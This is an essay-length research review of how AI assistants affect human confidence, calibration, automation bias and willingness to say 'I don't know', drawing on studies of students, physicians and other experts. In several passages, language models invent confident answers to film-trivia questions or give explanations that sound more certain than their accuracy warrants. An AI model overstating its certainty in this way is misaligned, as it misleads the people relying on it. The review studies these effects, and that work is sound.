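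Gaviria and Corredor tested whether people overrate their understanding more when they have less attention available to check it. They gave 255 students memory tasks while the students rated their understanding of historical events. The harder memory task had no direct effect on how much students overrated their understanding. In a later exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated their understanding more, and those who reasoned more analytically overrated it less. This fits the idea that people need effort to notice that they don't understand something, but the evidence is weak.

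People often discover gaps in their understanding when they try to write an explanation. Reading an assistant's explanation removes the need to write one, and it can also strengthen the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26.

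Those ratings don't show whether anyone understood the system better. A stronger test is to ask people to predict what the system will do next. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

### Looking something up and feeling that one knew it

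In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's estimates of their own knowledge. In the basic design, some people searched online for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even though their searches had taught them nothing about those topics.

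Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation describing nine experiments, concludes that the effect depends on which cues people have while they search.

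A rise in self-ratings isn't enough to show overconfidence, since the ratings might have been too low before. Adrian Ward's experiments, which the British Psychological Society summarized, came closer to showing it by comparing predictions with scores. People who had used Google on one test predicted that they would do better on a second test, taken without outside help, than people who hadn't used it, but their scores were no better.

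It is unclear whether assistants would make this worse. Users no longer have to choose a page and find the relevant passage, which might make it harder for them to notice how much help they had. But Eliseev and Marsh found less inflation among people who only read, and someone who receives a finished answer is in some ways more like a reader than a searcher. An assistant also replies as a separate speaker, which could remind users that the knowledge isn't theirs.

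In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue that people treat work they produced with a language model as evidence of their own competence, partly because its fluency resembles that of a skilled person. They say this can happen even when the work contains no mistakes, so an accurate assistant could still leave people overconfident in their own ability. They present no experiment to test this.

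### How far people overestimate a model's answers

People can trust an assistant too much even if they never mistake its knowledge for their own. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. The team selected 350 questions for GPT-3.5 and 350 for PaLM 2, covering ten topics. They also used 336 trivia questions, which a small version of GPT-4o answered in a few words. The team favoured questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. On the 5,000 trivia questions the team chose from, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time.

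The team measured a model's own confidence in a multiple-choice answer as the probability it gave to that answer over the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The "calibration gap" is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence matches it. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the table, lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

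| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
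| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people's confidence in the multiple-choice answers was off by 26 to 29 points on average, mostly because it was too high. The calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and about 14 for PaLM 2, but only 2.4 for GPT-4o. We can't tell whether the gap was smaller because GPT-4o was a newer model or because its trivia questions were easier to judge than the academic ones. The model would have been right far more often on a random sample of the trivia questions, so people with the same confidence might not have been overconfident. But GPT-4o had the largest discrimination gap.

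A second experiment varied the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers came with only a nine-word statement of how sure the model was. The long explanations raised people's confidence, but discrimination was only 0.54 with them, compared with 0.57 with the bare statement. This isn't quite a test of fluency, because longer explanations take more effort to read. People may have taken a longer explanation as a sign that the model had better reasons.

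Hedging did affect people's confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, the team kept only the ratings where it did. Both calibration and discrimination improved, as the table shows. The team chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which overstates the improvement. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

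Matched wording helped people tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to replace those answers with better ones, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations may sound more certain than the model is. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Alternatively, once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments didn't test either reason.

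The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones can express uncertainty by declining to answer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that in a test of short factual answers, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% of the questions wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. An outsider can easily understand a refusal, but she can't use it to judge how far to trust the answers she does get.

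Many newer models also display reasoning steps before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that this encourages people to see the model as intellectually superior and to defer to it. If so, displayed reasoning could raise confidence in the same way as a long explanation. It could also give a reader who knows the field more chances to find a mistake.

### Illusions of understanding among scientists

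Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions:

- The illusion of explanatory depth: a scientist thinks she understands something more deeply than she does. For example, she builds a model that predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy and concludes that she knows what causes it.
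- The illusion of exploratory breadth: scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity: scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

The first is closest to what Rozenblit and Keil studied. The second could also affect an outsider. For example, a physicist who asks an assistant about economic inflation might receive five mathematical theories and believe she has seen the whole debate, without learning that some economists explain inflation mainly through political conflict.

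Messeri and Crockett think these illusions grow out of a useful habit of relying on what others know, since nobody can know everything. People sometimes mistake that knowledge for their own. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had no basis for doing so. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to trust AI in a similar way because it seems objective and offers simple, broad and quantitative answers, which people find satisfying. They also argue that more accurate AI won't solve the problem. That is plausible for the illusion of depth, since a scientist can overrate her understanding of a correct answer. But if she only wants to know whether the answer is correct, more accurate AI makes her confidence more justified.

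Their article is an argument, and much of the evidence they cite comes from members of the public. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) have since argued, in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, with or without AI. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was most likely but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

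In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions. He argues that all explanations are incomplete and that scientists who try to falsify their theories know their explanations are provisional. Heck is right that incomplete understanding isn't an illusion if the scientist knows it is incomplete. But a scientist who knows that explanations in general are incomplete may still miss the gap in a particular one.

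Heck recommends formal models as a way to expose illusions, while Shiffrin and colleagues warn that models which predict well can create them. Both can be right, because writing a theory as equations forces a scientist to state each assumption, but if the equations then fit the data, she may stop asking whether the assumptions are true. If an assistant writes the equations for her, she could lose the benefit of stating the assumptions herself and still be misled by a good fit.

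### Does fluency mislead outsiders more than insiders?

Messeri and Crockett consider AI riskier when scientists use it outside their own expertise, because the scientists can't tell when a result is too good to be true. But their paper leaves open whether expertise protects scientists from illusions in their own field. Kim and colleagues similarly assume that people without expertise will miss errors in fluent work. Neither paper compares people working in their own field with people working outside it.

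Messeri and Crockett also say that people trust AI more outside their expertise. They cite *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), in which Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore compared members of the public with professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on advice from an algorithm, which made them less accurate. The advice was numerical, so the study doesn't show how either group would respond to fluent prose.

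Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to score above 50% on a topic with people who expected to score below it. For GPT-3.5, calibration error was 28.9 points in the first group and 29.2 in the second, and discrimination was 0.60 in the first and 0.58 in the second. Feeling knowledgeable therefore made no clear difference to either measure, but the team didn't compare specialists with non-specialists.

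Better evidence that outsiders are easier to mislead comes from human-written text. In an experiment published in 2024, Alexander Bower, Steyvers and others asked participants to read short descriptions of pictures and judge which writers knew more about subjects such as basketball. Participants who knew little about a subject relied on the number of specific statements in a description, true or false. Those who knew more gave writers lower ratings for false ones. Assistants readily supply names, dates and figures, which may impress outsiders even when they are wrong.

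Collins and colleagues found a similar difference with AI-written answers. Physicists gave very low marks to answers from fringe versions of ChatGPT, while their colleagues from other fields couldn't tell these answers from the standard version's. But only a few people took part, and the physicists were marking the answers carefully. An insider reading quickly might not use her knowledge.

Experiments on repetition suggest that a statement can seem more believable because it is easier to process. People process a statement more easily when they have seen it before, and they are more likely to call it true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that this happens even with false statements that contradict what people know, such as that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots. An economist skimming a fluent summary of her own field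 could miss a mistake for the same reason, though she would probably catch it if someone asked her to check.

None of these experiments gave insiders and outsiders the same assistant's explanations while varying how easy they were to read. Such an experiment would test whether easier prose raises outsiders' confidence in wrong answers more than insiders'. It would also help to include the specialist papers that outsiders would otherwise have to read. A physicist who struggles through a paper on labour economics is reminded on every page that she is outside her field. She may learn more from an assistant's plain summary, but she wouldn't get that reminder.

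## Automation bias and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Ballantyne advises an expert who lacks another field's evidence to learn it or to answer less. A physicist who doesn't know whether a payroll tax reduces employment can simply say so. But if an AI assistant has just given her an answer, repeating it may seem more natural than admitting ignorance. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position since pilots began flying with computers that diagnosed faults in the plane.

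### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error). A pilot makes a commission error if he shuts down a healthy engine because a computer displays a fire warning, even though his other instruments look normal. He makes an omission error if he fails to notice that the plane is drifting off course because no alarm sounded.

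Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and all of them had instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Most students also followed the aid when its directions contradicted the instruments. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

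Researchers later found the same errors in medicine. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that people reading mammograms were less likely to find certain cancers when a detection program had failed to mark them than when no program was used. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that language models make automation bias more likely because they write fluently and confidently, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

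An outsider can make both errors with an assistant. If a physicist asks it to criticize her theory of inflation and it raises two objections, she may assume there are no others, which is an omission error. Someone who asks for a paper about an impossibly heavy neutron star makes the same error if they take the assistant's silence about the mass as a sign that such stars exist. Most experiments with AI advice have tested only commission errors, so they may miss part of the problem.

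### Some errors come from sensible reliance

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities. They treat it as a behavior rather than a feeling, so a tired doctor can overrely on a system by entering its diagnosis in the notes despite distrusting it. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is ignoring a system that would have helped.

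A person can use good judgment and still follow a wrong answer. Suppose an outsider would get 40 of 100 questions right alone, but she adopts every answer of an assistant that gets 90 right. She will make ten commission errors, but she would have made 60 errors alone. A researcher who looked only at those ten questions would see someone who follows wrong advice every time. She relies on the assistant too much only if she had good reason to doubt some of the ten wrong answers, or if her average confidence in the answers is above 90%.

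Researchers can also mistake agreement for reliance. A doctor whose diagnosis matches an AI system's wrong diagnosis may have followed the system or made the same mistake independently. These possibilities are especially hard to tell apart when the advice arrives early. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, the AI system made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses.

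Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this confusion, both of which require people to answer before they see the advice. One is to count how often people switch to the system's answer. The other, for numerical estimates, is to measure how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the physicist first guesses that a tax will cut employment by 2%, the assistant says 6%, and she settles on 5%, the weight of advice is 3/4. This measures how much she relied on the advice, but whether that was too much depends on how good the advice was compared with her own guess.

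### Six questions about films

Few experiments on AI advice have let people decline to answer a question they can't answer well. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an assistant makes people less willing to suspend judgment. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

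Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom describe online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly every question wrong. Participants knew it only as an AI tool. The researchers wanted bad advice because following good advice is usually sensible, which makes overreliance hard to detect.

In the first experiment, 314 people either had no AI assistant or could ask one about each question. Those without it suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and those with it on only 6%. The assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using saved answers from the model. This time the figures were 44% without the assistant and 3% with it.

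In Study 2, 812 people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Half of them gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss if they declined to answer.

| | No assistant, no payments | Assistant, no payments | No assistant, payments | Assistant, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment suspended | 17.3% | 1.4% | 21.1% | 1.8% |
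| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 2.0 | 65.9 | 4.3 | 56.2 |

Without payments, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and lowered accuracy from 28% to 10%. Average overconfidence, the gap between the two, rose from about 2 points to about 66. The last row of the table is only a rough measure, because participants also rated their confidence on questions they had declined to answer, and these count as not correct.

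An accuracy of 10% is about what someone would get by copying. The team had saved three answers to each question, and only two of those 18 answers could be marked correct. One gave an acceptable colour for a turtle, and the other described a uniform as white with dark blue trim, when the accepted answers included "white". Someone who always copied a saved answer would score 11% if the team accepted the uniform answer and 6% if it didn't. People without the assistant got 28% right, so some of those who used it must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

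### What payments changed

With these payments, answering a question was worth it only for someone who was more than 50% likely to be right. If p is the chance of being right, the expected gain is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

which is below zero whenever p is less than a half. People without the assistant answered 79% of the questions and got 42% of those right, so at these rates they would have lost about 7 cents each over the six questions. People with the assistant would have lost about 38 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. So people were too willing to answer even without an assistant, but having one made this much more costly.

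Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payments would make people suspend judgment more often, and that this effect would be weaker when the assistant was available. In Study 2, payments did not significantly change how often people suspended judgment, with or without the assistant. The team thought that people might have forgotten about the payments, which the instructions mentioned only once, or that rating their confidence might have encouraged them to guess.

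In Study 3, they therefore reminded 843 people of the payments at every question and didn't ask about confidence. Payments now raised the rate of suspended judgment from 32% to 41% without the assistant, and from 2% to 8% with it. In Study 4, 853 people took the same test, but the assistant's answer appeared automatically. Payments raised the rate from 1% to 7% among people who saw these answers. The rise among people who didn't see them, from 35% to 39%, was not significant. The assistant did not significantly weaken the effect of payments in any of the three experiments, so the prediction failed.

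Among people who had the assistant, payments raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. Among people without it, payments raised accuracy only in Study 2. Participants who could choose whether to consult the assistant also did so less often when money was at stake. In Study 3, for instance, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Similarly, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

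Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the assistant reduced people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. That seems right but incomplete, since even with payments, people who had the assistant were only a little more than half as accurate as people who didn't. But ten cents is a small sum, and a physicist whose reputation depends on a claim about economics might check more carefully.

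### Was it unreasonable to trust the assistant?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in suspended judgment can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know this. Someone whose assistant has answered hundreds of factual questions correctly has some reason to expect it to know about a film. If she is 76% sure of its answer, she should give that answer instead of declining, so any mistake she made was in being that confident.

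How serious that mistake was depends on how often assistants get such questions right. In July 2026, the team put the six questions to three stronger models. By the team's list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and all three models got the vehicle question wrong. A person who copied ChatGPT-5.5's answers with 76% confidence would have been right 83% of the time and slightly underconfident. Six questions are far too few to measure a model's accuracy, but they show that the same level of trust could be too high for one assistant and too low for another.

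We therefore can't tell from the experiments how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not set out to measure. They also say nobody has tested whether people's willingness to suspend judgment falls as much when the advice is usually right. If it does, the change could be an improvement, because more of their answers would be correct.

The experiments don't show how willing an expert would be to suspend judgment in an unfamiliar field, because the participants were not experts working outside their field and remembering the colour of a turtle takes no specialist skill. The film questions do show that invented answers can look good enough for people to adopt them with high confidence. Researchers have to give people both good and bad advice to learn whether they are more confident in the good advice.

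### An assistant that is right half the time

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

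In the first experiment, conducted in a laboratory with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it wasn't, including the puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

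About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so people who had it got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, about 5 points more than people who didn't. But their average confidence was 77.0%, nearly 12 points higher than the 65.3% average among people without it. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was therefore about 26 points with the assistant and 20 points without it.

Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. With an assistant that was always right, people would have got about 71% of the puzzles right. If their confidence had still been 77%, they would have been overconfident by only 6 points, much less than people with no assistant. So an assistant could reduce or increase overconfidence depending on its accuracy, even if people can't tell how accurate it is.

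In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Among those with the 30-second limit who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 71% when its answer was right and 12% when it was wrong. Someone working outside their expertise who needs an answer before a meeting might therefore do much better with a good assistant and much worse with a bad one.

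In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% for participants who had neither the money nor the feedback. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 46% when the assistant was wrong, and from 69% to 81% when it was right. Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell how much each helped. In this experiment they also measured confidence on each puzzle, and participants were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

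Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer "cognitive surrender". By their classification, people surrendered in 73% of the cases where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. But Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly decided on 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. More than half of the people without an assistant also got such puzzles wrong. The study does show that people could have thought more critically, since money and feedback led them to reject more of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system may be better than its user at some tasks.

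Feedback seems to help people a great deal in learning how good an assistant is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that had argued only for right answers or only for wrong ones in earlier conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been right was no more persuasive than the other (38% versus 48%).

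Jones and colleagues gave feedback within minutes, but an outsider who seldom gets feedback could use an assistant a hundred times without learning how reliable it is on her questions.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice in their own field

People who know a subject are more likely to notice a wrong answer, but it can still mislead them. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the ordinary advice. Their first-choice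 diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include three cases in which nobody received wrong advice. If all the harm came from the other three, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone.

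Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, compared cornea specialists with other ophthalmologists. They showed the 23 doctors 60 photographs of inflamed corneas and asked whether the cause was an infection or an immune reaction, which affects whether to prescribe steroids. The doctors then looked at the photographs again with diagnoses from an AI system, 30% of which the researchers had changed to be wrong.

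On the photographs with wrong diagnoses, corneal specialists' accuracy fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, which was not a significant change. Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 30.2% among other board-certified ophthalmologists and from 53.1% to 32.7% among trainees. The other certified ophthalmologists are perhaps the closest of these groups to Ballantyne's trespassers, since they were experts in a neighbouring field, and the wrong advice misled them about as much as it did the trainees.

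But there were only seven corneal specialists, seven other certified ophthalmologists and nine trainees, and everyone first saw the photographs without the AI system. A somewhat larger group of specialists might have shown a clear fall too. When the system's diagnosis was correct, the accuracy of all 23 doctors rose from 83.3% to 92.1%, and across the whole set of photographs the system made almost no difference.

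Two other comparisons involve different kinds of work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge, with help from GPT-4, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gave misleading AI advice to non-experts on a task about art and to dermatology professionals on a task in their own field. The table gives the share of answers each group got wrong. For Chen and colleagues, it uses the version in which people saw the AI's judgment without an explanation.

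| Group | Errors without AI advice | Errors with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Corneal specialists | 40% | 47% |
| Other certified ophthalmologists | 41% | 70% |
| Trainee ophthalmologists | 47% | 67% |
| Trained tutors | 52% | 66% |
| Public, on the tutors' task | 54% | 76% |
| Dermatology professionals | 49% | 56% |
| Non-experts, on the art task | 49% | 66% |

Errors rose in every group when the advice was wrong. The increase was smaller among corneal specialists than among the other ophthalmologists, and smaller among tutors than among the public. But it was larger among certified ophthalmologists who didn't specialize in the cornea than among trainees, so more training in a neighbouring specialty didn't help. Before seeing any advice, the specialists and tutors were only slightly more accurate than their comparison groups on the same questions, partly because Maehara and colleagues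 deliberately planted wrong advice on hard photographs. So the specialists may have resisted the wrong advice partly because they trusted their own judgment more, and not only because they could see what was wrong with it. The dermatologists and the art group had different tasks, so the gap between them may have little to do with expertise.

Experience also helped in a study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all had error rates of about 18% to 20%. With wrong suggestions, their error rates were 80%, 75%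 and 55%. The study doesn't show what their error rates would have been with no suggestion.

Students may be particularly easy to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points among all participants. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both among students and overall, so students would still have gained from a system that was right more often than not.

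Few of these studies measured confidence. One that did, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the system was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the system than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right. Like the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, they seem to have gained some confidence just from having advice.

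### Doctors treating an unfamiliar disease

Most of these doctors could compare the AI system's advice with what they already knew. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians a task where their medical knowledge couldn't help, which was to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, using an experimental drug. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

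The physicians saw whether each patient recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were useless. Yet they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' trust in the labels affected the evidence they saw. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, they would have seen about 19 of those 30 patients recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Someone who compared only the number of recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To notice the mistake, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

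Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, though that was a separate study and didn't describe the labels as coming from AI. In a second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone, and physicians failed to notice that too. This is some evidence against the argument that general skills carry over to unfamiliar problems. Doctors learn to judge whether treatments work, but these doctors didn't do so reliably when they knew nothing about the disease and had already been given AI labels indicating what to expect.

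### Experts who ignore good advice

An expert who resists wrong advice may resist right advice too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments were right 80% of the time. Across all versions of the task, the tutors got 71.2% right, while members of the public with no tutoring experience got 74.7%. The tutors followed fewer of GPT-4's wrong judgments, but they overruled so many right ones that they were less accurate overall. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have been more accurate than either group. However, the tutors weren't much like specialists on this task. Without AI, they did no better than the public, and everyone had read the same guidelines on effective praise.

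The dermatology professionals in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* show the same trade-off. When they started with the right answer and the AI advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the people judging art. But when they started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, they changed to the right answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early signs of oesophageal cancer disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

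*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern with language models. Less experienced physicians performed better when given a model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not. The specialists may have had less to learn from the lists or paid less attention to them. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced physicians benefited much less.

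Professionals can also rely on AI too much. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of whom were nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the right ones. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found ten studies of whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice, with mixed results. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful.

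*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that whether people accept advice depends most on how competent they feel. Those who feel more capable are less willing to defer. In their own field, this feeling is at least partly justified, since specialists catch more of the AI's mistakes. But people working outside their field may feel just as capable even though they can't catch those mistakes.

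An expert outside her field could therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. If she feels like a novice, she may accept nearly everything the assistant tells her, which works well when the assistant is reliable. If she still feels like an expert, she may accept its answers only when they agree with her. She would then be no more accurate than without the assistant, but every answer that agreed with her would make her more confident.

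## Judging one's own performance when an assistant has helped

How competent an expert feels affects which of an assistant's answers she accepts, and that feeling comes partly from her own work. A physicist who spends an afternoon writing a page about payroll taxes by herself may produce something thin and conclude that she doesn't know much about the subject. With an assistant, she can produce in ten minutes a page that reads like an economist's. The page is better, but it is much weaker evidence of what she knows. Koch makes the same point about essays by novices, which used to read like novices' work but can now look like experts'.

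She also doesn't experience the difficulty of the work. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their own thinking, especially novices.

Koch also describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which some students practised mathematics with GPT-4. They did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse on a later test where nobody could use it. A student who judged her ability by her practice results would have badly overestimated it, even if she knew exactly how many practice problems she had got right.

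### Twenty questions from a law school test

The best-known experiments on this problem appear in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The team, led by Aalto University in Finland, asked people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The problems needed no knowledge of law. Each one appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, with a button for copying the problem, and participants had to send at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

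All 246 participants in Study 1 used ChatGPT. The team compared them with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for an earlier study by Rachel Jansen and colleagues. The ChatGPT users averaged 13.0 out of 20, compared with 9.5 for the earlier group. On average, they thought they had scored 16.5, although nobody in Study 1 scored higher than 16.

In Study 2, the team recruited its own comparison group and promised everyone extra money for estimating their score accurately.

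| | Study 1, ChatGPT | Study 2, ChatGPT | Study 2, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

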